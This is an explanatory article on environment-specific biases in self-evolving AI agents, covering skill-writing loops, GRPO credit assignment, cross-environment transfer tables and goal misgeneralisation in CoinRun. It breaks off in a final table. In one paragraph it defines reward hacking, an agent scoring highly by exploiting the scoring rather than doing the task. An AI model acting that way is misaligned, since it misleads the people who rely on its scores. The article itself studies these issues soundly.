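# Environment-specific biases in self-evolving AI agents

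## What a self-evolving agent is and what counts as an environment-specific bias

A self-evolving agent is an AI agent that changes its own weights, memory, skills or code using feedback from its past attempts. Most current AI agents consist of a language model that reads its instructions, takes an action such as running a command or calling a web service, sees the result and chooses the next action. Unlike an ordinary agent, which keeps nothing once the task is over, a self-evolving agent keeps changes that affect how it handles later tasks.

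An agent that practises in one environment learns some habits that help it anywhere and others that work only because of some feature of that environment. An environment-specific bias is a systematic tendency that an agent learned because it raised the agent's score in one environment, and that the agent carries to others where it does not. Research on these biases is new. Most of the evidence comes from preprints of 2025 and 2026, and much of it from small open models, so individual results should be read with some caution.

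The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets feedback from. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models it as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The model has sets of goals, states, actions and observations, and functions that determine how each action changes the state, what the agent then observes and what reward it gets. Environments can differ in any of these parts, and an agent can come to depend on any of them.

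### A spreadsheet agent and its feedback loop

In *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026), an agent called the solver receives an Excel workbook and an instruction, such as to fill in the blank cells of a financial model. It edits the workbook with Python and saves it. A checking program then recalculates every formula and compares the result cell by cell with a reference workbook. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A program or other judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded is called a verifier. The solver's language model (here Claude Sonnet 5.5) is its backbone, and the code around the model, which supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow, is its harness.

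The solver attempts each of 57 training tasks three times. A second agent, the evolver, which in this experiment runs on the same model, reads the logs and scores and writes a set of stored skills. Each skill is a folder containing written instructions and sometimes a few scripts. The solver always sees each skill's one-line description and opens the full instructions when the description matches the task. The solver then tries the training tasks again with the new skills, and the evolver revises them based on the results. This cycle is the feedback loop. After three rounds of writing, Huang and colleagues tested the final skills on 104 held-out tasks. With three attempts per task, the solver passed 81 of 312 attempts without skills and 126 of 312 with them.

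Gao and colleagues write one turn of the loop as f(Π, τ, r) = Π′. An update strategy f takes the current agent Π, the record τ of what it did and the feedback r, and returns a changed agent Π′. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) add a check before adoption. The loop produces a candidate, which replaces the old agent only if it passes. Many systems keep a new skill only when it raises a validation score. Huang and colleagues keep every new skill because they consider such scores too noisy to choose by.

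Zhou and colleagues also separate changes to the agent from changes to its output. A solver that corrects a formula after an error message has improved one workbook, but it has evolved only if it retains something from the episode and uses it again. They also require that the reuse improve later work. Gao and colleagues require only a persistent change that comes from the agent's own experience and is aimed at improvement. The looser definition is better for studying bias, because the agents of most interest are often the ones that changed and got worse.

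### Two routes of change

An agent can store a lesson in the weights of its backbone, or in its harness without changing the backbone.

The usual way to change the weights is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions from higher-scoring attempts more probable. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and with 7 billion parameters, in five environments that included a simulated web shop and a text-based household. The model made eight attempts at each task, the environment scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights based on the scores. Nobody can read the rule the model has learned directly from its new weights.

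The other route keeps the parameters frozen. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, write the update as c(t+1) = f(c(t), H(t)), where c is the harness and H is the experience collected so far. They compare three methods, each allowed to edit more of the harness than the one before. ReasoningBank stores short lessons from past episodes and retrieves the most similar one for each new task. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the prompt that the agent receives with every task. Meta-Harness lets a coding agent edit the prompt, the memory, the skill files and the control code. Some systems combine the two routes, and *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts published methods by whether they update weights, external memory or both.

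The route affects how visible a bias will be. Huang and colleagues point out that people can read a written instruction, dispute it and hand it unchanged to another agent. Zhou and colleagues rank the targets by depth, with memories and skills at the surface, control code below them and model parameters deepest. A lesson stored deeper can influence more decisions and is harder to trace or undo. But the shallow route doesn't necessarily produce fewer biases, because a single line in a shared prompt reaches every future task.

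### What the definition includes and leaves out

A tendency counts as an environment-specific bias if it meets two conditions. The agent must have acquired it through its feedback loop, which rules out habits that the backbone model brought from its original training. The agent must also still follow it in some other environment where it brings no benefit or does harm. Two plausible forms, according to Chen and colleagues, are formatting templates specific to one benchmark and action sequences that work in only one environment.

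Useful specialisation satisfies the first part but not the second. One of the four final skills in the spreadsheet experiment covers a single family of real-estate valuation workbooks. Knowing that family's conventions helps with those workbooks and does no harm elsewhere as long as the solver doesn't load the skill. But the skill's description tells the solver to load it first for any workbook with one of several signs, such as a sheet named "Valuation". Another firm's workbook could easily have such a sheet but follow different conventions, and the same knowledge would then be a bias.

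The experiments of Chen and colleagues include two groups of tasks in which the agent must serve user requests by calling the same software functions. In the first group, the requests lack necessary details and the agent has to ask for them. In the second, the requests are complete and the scoring penalises needless questions, so the habit of asking that suits the first group lowers the agent's score.

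Forgetting is a different kind of loss, in which later learning destroys an earlier ability. Chen and colleagues measure the two separately. Interference is a drop below the original, unevolved harness on a group of tasks that the agent has not yet trained on. Forgetting is the drop between the end of training on a group and the end of the whole sequence. After 50 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text environment for science experiments, the prompt that GEPA had rewritten scored 5.5 percentage points below the original on function-calling requests, which the agent had not yet trained on. In another sequence, GEPA gained 15.5 points on requests with missing details, then lost 13 of them while it trained on complete requests. The first result looks like environment-specific bias and the second counts as forgetting, but a newly learned habit of not asking for missing details would produce the same kind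 of loss, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

An agent that overfits in the ordinary sense does well on the tasks it learned from and worse on new tasks of the same kind from the same environment. Testing on new tasks can miss an environment-specific bias, because tasks from the same source share the feature the bias depends on. If every workbook in a collection keeps its inputs on the first sheet, an agent that always looks there will do as well on held-out workbooks as on training ones. In practice there is no sharp boundary between the two problems. Skill overfitting, where a stored skill fits the tasks that produced it and little else, is at the narrow end of the range between them.

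An environment-specific bias differs from reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Better scoring would expose reward hacking immediately, but an environment-specific bias can arise even when the scoring has no flaws. "Bias" here also does not mean prejudice about groups of people, as it usually does in discussions of AI fairness, since an agent that treats everyone alike can still press the wrong button on every unfamiliar page.

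### Four widening tests

How well a lesson transfers depends on how much the new setting differs from the one where the agent learned it. Four tests use increasingly different settings. The spreadsheet cases in the last column are illustrations.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | For the spreadsheet agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The particular tasks | Observations, actions, rules, scoring | Workbooks it has never seen, from the same collection |
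| Changed surface | Names, layout, appearance | The goal and the underlying rules | The same model with renamed sheets and columns in another order |
| Changed interface or rules | Available actions, or what they do | The goal | Locked formula cells, or a different editing tool |
| Different environment | Most of the above, often the goal too | The agent | Answering questions from a database |

Even the new-tasks test needs care, because related tasks can leak answers across the split. Huang and colleagues therefore put all tasks that share a reference workbook or a family of formulas into the same set. Agents also do not always improve on new tasks. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-driven scientific research, four agent systems evolved on 38 modelling tasks and were then tested on 20 new ones of the same type. Two improved by a little over 1% and two declined, by 1.6% and 3.3%.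 HyperAgents, one of the two that declined, had stored a rule to submit the simplest model when several candidates score within one standard error of the best. Its mean score in the life sciences fell from 0.499 to 0.484. The rule sounds like good general advice, so a stored lesson should not be judged by how general it sounds. In a compatible result, *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) finds that agents that learn only from failures are better at repairing the failures they observed than at building abilities that generalise.

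Surface changes sometimes harm an agent's learning, though they should not. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which measures how agents learn in unfamiliar games, found that new layouts or characters can slow an agent's improvement even when the rules stay the same.

A change of interface or rules can break the assumptions behind a strategy. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) take a successful attempt at a computer-terminal task, identify an assumption it relied on, change the environment so that the assumption no longer holds, and check that the task is still solvable. Agents did markedly worse on the altered tasks. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) does something similar for websites and covers both kinds of change. It keeps the goal and success criteria fixed and varies what triggers a skill, what the agent sees on the page, or whether the skill's steps can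 still run.

The most distant test environments differ from the training environment in almost every respect. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, its score there rose from 67.0 to 88.8, while its score in the web shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. But an environment labeled "different" can share more with the training environment than the label suggests. *Trace2Skill* (2026) evolves skills on 200 spreadsheet tasks and tests them on two outside collections of questions about tables, but first converts those collections into spreadsheet format. The questions and data therefore change, but much of the interface stays the same.

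A poor score on any of these tests is not enough to show a bias, because the new setting may simply be harder. The right baseline is the same agent's score on the same test before it learned anything. A drop below that baseline is negative transfer, which is much better evidence of a harmful tendency than a gain that failed to carry over.

### Why feedback underdetermines what the agent learns

The agent gets feedback only from situations that occurred. If two rules lead to equally good results in all of them, the feedback gives no reason to prefer either one. This is called underdetermination, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows how complete it can be.

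Suppose an agent can follow a general rule or a shortcut. Each succeeds on 0.9 of the tasks in the training environment. Elsewhere the general rule succeeds on 0.7 and the shortcut on 0.1. Let the agent use the general rule with probability p. Its training score is

0.9p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9

for every value of p, while its score elsewhere is

0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p.

An agent that always uses the shortcut and an agent that never does both score 0.9 in the training environment. In other environments, the first scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.7. More tasks from the training environment would not help tell them apart, because they would only measure the 0.9 more precisely.

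If a fraction q of the training tasks resemble the ones found elsewhere, the training score becomes 0.9 − 0.8q + 0.6qp, which rises with p. With q at 2%, moving from the shortcut to the general rule raises the score by 0.012. An RL run with a very large number of attempts might be able to exploit this small advantage. A method that rewrites a skill after looking at 57 tasks probably could not, because 0.012 amounts to less than one task in 57, and Huang and colleagues found that between 7% and 21% of their spreadsheet tasks passed on some attempts and failed on others. The example also favours the general rule by assuming that it ties with the shortcut on the other training tasks. Where the shortcut scores slightly higher in training, feedback pushes the agent towards it.

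Something other than the score must then determine what the agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect RL agents to learn whichever goal is easier to learn. A substitute goal may be easier because it depends on simpler features than the intended one, or because the agent succeeds at it more often along the way. For written skills, the instructions to the writer might also matter, though they don't guarantee that the skills will be general. Huang and colleagues told their evolver that skills specific to the training tasks would not transfer, but its skills still cited the file names of training tasks.

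Langosco and colleagues also gave the best-known demonstration, some years before the current wave of self-evolving agents. They used CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced. The player starts at the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. The coin is always at the far right, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to get the coin or to go to the right-hand end. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 generated levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a further test, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through.

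Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Environment-specific bias is broader because it also includes habits that simply make an agent incompetent in a new place. Raw success rates can hide either problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline put the rate at 55.50%, so the agent was mostly running into the coin on its way past.

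The size of the training set did not prevent this, because the coin was in the same position in all 100,000 levels. Randomising its position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. These figures do not apply to every environment. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze, they widened the region where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

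These agents were small neural networks that learned from pixels, with no prior knowledge of what a coin is for. A language model starts with extensive knowledge of shops, spreadsheets and instructions, which may favour the intended rule or some familiar shortcut. The coin experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn the wrong lesson despite good scoring and plenty of practice, but it does not estimate how often this happens to agents built on language models.

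## How reinforcement learning ties a model to its training environment

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the most common RL algorithm for agents built on language models, according to Xi and colleagues, who used it in their own experiments. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and makes the model more likely to act as it did in the better ones. The comparison shows which attempts went better but not why, so GRPO reinforces whatever helped, including behaviour that relies on features other environments lack.

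### One update of GRPO

Take an agent that has to buy a described product in a simulated web shop. The model first makes several attempts at the task, eight in the experiments of Xi and colleagues. All of them start from the same instruction, and they differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The environment then scores each attempt, say 1 for the right product and 0 for anything else. From each score the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage:

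Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Here Rᵢ is the score of attempt i and G is the number of attempts. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and to lower it for those in attempts with a negative advantage.

Suppose six of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433, about +0.58, and each failure gets −0.75/0.433, about −1.73. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value, so if only two attempts had succeeded, each success would get +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the advantages are zero, so the model learns only from tasks that it solves on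 some attempts but not others.

The full objective also limits how far the model can move. Let rᵢ be the probability of attempt i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The algorithm maximises the group average of

min(rᵢAᵢ, clip(rᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD_KL

The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, for example, raising a successful attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit in that update. The last term is a penalty, with strength β, that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference copy. Both the clipping and the penalty slow the model's change, whether it is learning a habit that helps everywhere or one that helps only in the training environment.

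### Which habits get the credit

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the only reward comes at the end, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. It also points out that when an attempt succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, training reinforces the irrelevant filler around that step too. An agent's attempt can include dozens of actions, and *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that standard GRPO gives them all the same advantage. Some variants also do this. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes one that counts each attempt's score once per turn when it computes the mean and standard deviation. This gives long attempts more weight, but every token in an attempt still gets the same advantage.

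Other implementations assign credit more finely. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) computes a separate advantage for each turn and excludes text from the environment, so the model trains only on its own output. If the environment displays a hint and the agent follows it, the agent's action receives credit but the text of the hint does not.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the web shop puts a "best match" badge beside the right product, and the agent sometimes clicks whatever has the badge. Adding up the advantages of the attempts in which it does so gives a rough measure of how strongly training reinforces the habit. With six successes and two failures, a habit that appears in five successes and no failures scores 5 × 0.58, or about +2.9. A habit that appears in all eight attempts scores 6 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73, which is zero apart from rounding. A habit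 that appears in three successes and one failure also scores zero. The score is positive only when the habit appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures.

Under shared credit, filler that appears equally often in good and bad attempts gains credit by chance in some groups and loses it in others, so over many groups the effect should roughly cancel out. The credit for clicking a useful badge does not cancel out, because clicking it really does raise the score in this shop. Finer credit assignment can remove accidental reinforcement, but even a perfect method would reinforce clicking the badge, since it has no information about shops without one.

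Reinforcement learning can also tie an agent to the names of its tools. An agent can choose a tool by reading its description or by recognising its name, and *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) points out that both methods earn the same reward as long as the interface never changes. On function-calling tasks, unfamiliar changes to the interface lowered an ordinarily trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%, although the tasks stayed the same.

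Training by imitation can tie a model to its environment even more tightly. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested agents that had learned by copying recorded attempts of a stronger model. They renamed the available actions but kept the full descriptions of what each action does. In WebShop, a simulated online store, one such agent, AgentLM-14B, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the new names were synonyms and to 3.1 when they were meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46 with the original names, 56.4 with the synonyms and 50.5 with the symbols. Renaming can also hurt a general model, however, and GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with the symbols. These figures don't carry over directly to RL, because an imitating model learns to reproduce particular strings whether or not they caused the success.

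### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi and colleagues measured how well a model's performance gains from RL in one environment transfer to others. Their five environments were WebShop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine; TextCraft, a text game about crafting Minecraft items; ALFWorld, a household described in text; and BabyAI, a grid world with coloured balls, keys and doors. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models (3B and 7B below) in one environment at a time and tested each trained model in all five. They averaged every score over eight attempts per test task.

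The held-in change is the trained model's gain over the untrained model in the environment it was trained in, measured on test tasks not used in training. The held-out change is its average gain in the other four environments. The table gives the change in points for each pairing, calculated from the scores that Xi and colleagues report, with the 3B model first and the 7B model second.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
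|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | +18.1 / +14.9 | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | +59.4 / +47.3 | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | +78.6 / +65.4 | +2.9 / +5.9 |
| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | +24.7 / +21.8 |

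Held-in gains average about 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model, while held-out gains average 3.32 and 3.44 points, or roughly 7% and 8% as much. Training in one environment usually improved performance slightly in others, but 12 of the 40 held-out results are lower than the untrained model's.

A second experiment by Xi and colleagues shows that RL teaches the model more than how to solve its training tasks. They divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones according to how often the untrained 7B model solved them, then trained only on the easy ones. The 7B model's score on hard WebShop tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Across the five environments, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones by an average of 45 points for the 3B model and 40 for the 7B model. Training the 7B model on the hard tasks themselves would have raised it by 45. Nearly all of the benefit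 therefore carried over to harder tasks in the same environment, although very little carried over to other environments.

Easy and hard tasks in the same environment share commands, an observation format and feedback with the same meaning. Much of what the models learned was probably about these shared features. The models also learned to work faster. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model needed 4.2 turns per task instead of 10.8, and wrote about 161 tokens instead of 625. This is a clear improvement in BabyAI, but an agent that has learned to look around less could miss something in an unfamiliar environment.

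The small held-out gains also need careful interpretation, because training can improve an agent without teaching it anything about the world. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the 7B model to predict what ALFWorld would display after each action. In one version, they replaced the score with a coin flip, so the reward carried no information about the environment or the answer. The model's success rate on ALFWorld tasks still rose from 11.5% to 30.4%, compared with 37.3% for the version with true scores. The share of steps it spent in loops fell from 24.7% to 1.9%. Xi and colleagues compared their trained models only with untrained ones, so some of their three-point gain could come from this kind of general effect rather than from transferred learning.

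### What goes right and wrong in a new place

After training in SearchQA, the 7B model scored 18.5 points higher in WebShop, the largest held-out gain in the table, plausibly because both environments require good search queries. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search bar and then chose from the wrong category, while the SearchQA-trained model searched for the key details and found the right item.

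Transfer in the other direction was weaker, and training in ALFWorld produced none. When an ALFWorld-trained model failed to find an answer in SearchQA, it kept sending nearly the same query and getting the same results, while a model trained in SearchQA made its queries more specific until one worked. Xi and colleagues think SearchQA and ALFWorld are hard to transfer to because they check actions strictly and give little feedback. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which gives a model trained elsewhere no information about what was wrong.

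For a more systematic comparison, GPT-5-mini sorted the failed attempts into eight types, including misreading the instruction, guessing instead of using the tools, issuing actions that the environment can't execute, and stopping too early or too late. Confirmation bias, in which the agent becomes sure of an answer and stops checking it, made up more than 10% of failures in every environment, whether or not the agent had trained there. In SearchQA, guessing accounted for 23.8% of failures after training in that environment and 21.2% after training elsewhere. These weaknesses evidently don't result from moving to a new environment.

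In WebShop, by contrast, agents trained there contradicted themselves or forgot what they had already done in 4.3% of their failures, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. Agents trained elsewhere also failed far more often, so the relative difference in the number of such errors was even larger. They seem to have had trouble keeping track of what mattered in long, unfamiliar pages. However, a language model labeled the failures, and a failure can easily fit more than one type.

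### The dispute over BabyAI's action list

The 7B model lost 18.3 points in WebShop after training in BabyAI, the worst result in the table. Xi and colleagues attribute the loss to BabyAI's list of valid actions at each step, which the other four environments lack. In one of their examples, the agent must go to a yellow ball, and the list has fifteen entries, such as "turn left", "pickup red ball 1" and "go to green key 1". The agent can copy an entry word for word. It can also see that no entry mentions a yellow ball, which suggests that it should look elsewhere. They argue that the model came to depend on the list, lost some of its ability to reason over many steps, and then failed to produce valid actions where there was no list.

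This is plausible under GRPO, because if copying from the list is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, every update strengthens it. But Xi and colleagues report no run in which they withheld the list during training, and their results for the 3B model fit the explanation poorly. The same training raised that model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, its largest held-out gain from any training, but lowered its ALFWorld score from 13.19 to 4.50, its largest held-out loss. The 7B model showed the opposite pattern, with a large loss in WebShop and a small gain in ALFWorld.

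Neither WebShop nor ALFWorld supplies a list at each step, so a simple dependence on lists should have hurt both models in both environments. Even if the larger model learned the dependence more thoroughly, its slight improvement in ALFWorld would need another explanation. Chance may explain some of the pattern, since averaging eight test attempts doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. It probably doesn't explain all of the 7B model's loss, because WebShop scores also fell when BabyAI training followed training in TextCraft or ALFWorld.

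A student project at Stanford University tested the explanation directly by training the 3B model in BabyAI with GRPO, either with the list shown at every turn or with only a few fixed examples of how to write an action. The model's success rate in BabyAI rose from 27.3% to 32.1% with the list and to 32.3% without it. Its success rate in ALFWorld stayed at 1.3% under both conditions.

The students then tested the models on BabyAI without the list. The untrained model's score fell from 27.3% to 18.8%, a loss of 8.5 points. The model that had trained with the list lost 4.8 points, and the one that had trained without it lost 4.2. Training with the list had apparently made the model less dependent on it. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld did not help either model. The students concluded that the list was not to blame and that the models had learned to act at once on the nearest plausible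 object, a strategy suited to BabyAI's short tasks. In one ALFWorld task that called for a heated apple, a trained model found no apple in the fridge, picked up a potato instead and got stuck trying to use it.

Their experiment is the right kind of test, but it does not settle the original case. It used the 3B model and did not test WebShop, so it did not include the pairing in which the 7B model lost 18 points. The ALFWorld score was 1.3%, or one game in 80, so a loss would have been almost impossible to detect. The students ran each condition only once. Their training improved BabyAI performance by 5 points, compared with about 25 for the 3B model in the study by Xi and colleagues, so a dependence that develops late in training might not have appeared.

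Other results suggest that models rely on such lists before any RL. Che and colleagues tested the untrained 7B model in ALFWorld with and without a list of valid actions. It succeeded in 11.48% of attempts with the list and 0.02% without it, and without the list about 98% of its steps led to no action. After they trained it to predict ALFWorld's responses, it scored 37.30% with the list and 8.95% without it. The trained model still did much worse without the list, but it kept about a quarter of its score, up from almost none. Someone who tests only the trained model could therefore mistake a reliance that the backbone had from the start for an environment-specific bias.

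A list of legal moves can also help a model learn. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model that learned tic-tac-toe by RL reached an average return of 0.75 when its prompt contained the list and 0.45 when it did not. Removing the list might therefore weaken training, though the Stanford students saw no such effect in BabyAI.

The evidence establishes fairly well that BabyAI training harmed the 7B model's performance in WebShop, but not that the action list caused the harm. Training the 7B model in BabyAI several times with the list and several times without it, then comparing the results in WebShop, would settle the question. The size of a loss is little help in identifying its cause. BabyAI differs from WebShop in its tasks, vocabulary and episode length as well as its action list, and a model could have come to depend on any of these.

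### Success in one attempt and in many

RL can also tie a model to its environment by narrowing the range of things it tries. Average success rates tend to hide this, so researchers compare two measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the usual estimate is

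pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. An agent that solves each of ten tasks 20% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.20 and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83. If training turns it into an agent that always solves three of the tasks and never solves the other seven, its pass@1 rises to 0.30 and its pass@8 falls to 0.30. The agent has improved by the usual measure, pass@1, but it can no longer solve most of the tasks, even with repeated attempts.

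In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this in real training. They applied RL to four small models in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into holes. In Sokoban, the pass@1 of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, while its pass@8 fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. In FrozenLake, its pass@1 rose from 17.2% to 22.1%, while its pass@8 fell from 49.2% to 30.7%.

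They call this exploration collapse and link it to how unfamiliar the environment is to the model. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. A Sokoban board, written as rows of symbols, had a perplexity of about 164 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Guessing at random among the seven possible symbols would have given 7, so the model's predictions were much worse than chance. In ALFWorld and WebShop, which describe their states in ordinary language, perplexity was low and both pass@1 and pass@8 rose with training.

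GRPO could produce such narrowing because each update strengthens the routes that have just succeeded, and rarely sampled alternatives have few chances to be reinforced. But the main experiments used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, so the effect is not peculiar to GRPO. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues tried plain GRPO on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model ended at zero on both measures in both games, which looks more like a failed training run than a narrowed strategy.

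The pattern doesn't hold throughout these results. In FrozenLake, pass@8 fell for all four models, but in Sokoban it rose for two and barely changed for a third, from 35.9% to 35.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Timing also seems to matter, since in Sokoban the success rate over many attempts (up to 1,024) rose during the first 400 training steps, then declined over the next 600.

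A falling pass@8 is only indirect evidence about transfer, because the tests took place in the game the model had trained on. It is relevant to other environments because an agent that has settled on one approach, rather than keeping several that work, has no alternative if a new environment blocks it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran one test across games, with a model that had first learned to predict how Sokoban boards change and then trained on the puzzle by RL. Its considerable skill at Sokoban did not help in FrozenLake, where it scored 15.9% on a single attempt, against 17.2% for the untrained model.

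RL may widen what an agent can do when the environment rewards combining several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained the 7B Qwen2.5 model with GRPO to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the untrained model solved 77 at least once and the trained model solved 81. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, both solved 84.

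The gain of four is the net result of five newly solved questions and one lost. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so the evidence that RL expanded the model's abilities is weak. The evidence that RL worked better than imitation is stronger. A model that learned from worked solutions to the same 200 training problems solved only 73 of the sequential questions. The RL model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and missed one that the imitation model solved. The search tool and its paragraphs were also of the same kind in training and testing, so even a real expansion would not show how the agent would do with a different tool.

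## Which properties of a training environment affect performance elsewhere

How much training harms an agent's performance elsewhere depends on the training environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu et al., 2026) proposes that two properties of the environment predict the amount of harm: how much information the agent must read at each step and how much planning the tasks require.

### Losses after training in one of four environments

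Each run used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, in one of four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban or ScienceWorld. Runs lasted 150 training steps, and every experiment was repeated with three random seeds. Each score is an average over the last four versions of the model saved during a run.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its success rates there had almost no room to fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting checkpoints. The WebShop checkpoint had 20 steps of RL in WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. It still scored only 3.1% in ScienceWorld, and further RL there did not help. The imitation checkpoint was trained to imitate a mix of expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and the WebShop checkpoint's attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. It scored 18.0% in ScienceWorld.

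The table gives success rates in percent, with bold marking the environment in which the model trained.

| Start | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop checkpoint | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
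| Imitation checkpoint | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| | ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Of the 18 scores in environments where the model did not train, 16 are below the starting score, and the other two are small gains in Sokoban. The average loss is 9.5 points from the WebShop checkpoint and 4.4 from the imitation checkpoint.

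Forgetting explains part of some of these losses. The WebShop checkpoint's success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.2% after ALFWorld training, but most of the 34.4% came from its recent training in WebShop. ALFWorld training undid part of that gain, and the model still scored well above the original Llama. Forgetting doesn't explain the fall in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8% after more WebShop training, because the WebShop checkpoint had never trained in ALFWorld.

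### Long observations and long tasks

Liu and colleagues measure the first property, which they call state information richness, by the average number of characters in the text that describes a state. They measure the second, planning complexity, by the average number of steps in an attempt. To measure both, they ran the imitation checkpoint 128 times in each environment, with a limit of 50 steps per attempt. A failed attempt counts as 50 steps, however early it went wrong.

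They then ranked the training environments. In each test environment, they ordered the trained models by success rate, treating differences of less than half a point as ties. They then added up each model's ranks, so a lower total is better. Among the models that started from the imitation checkpoint, for example, the one trained in ALFWorld came third in WebShop, second in Sokoban and third in ScienceWorld, for a total of 8.

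| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Success before training | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 18.0% | 3 |
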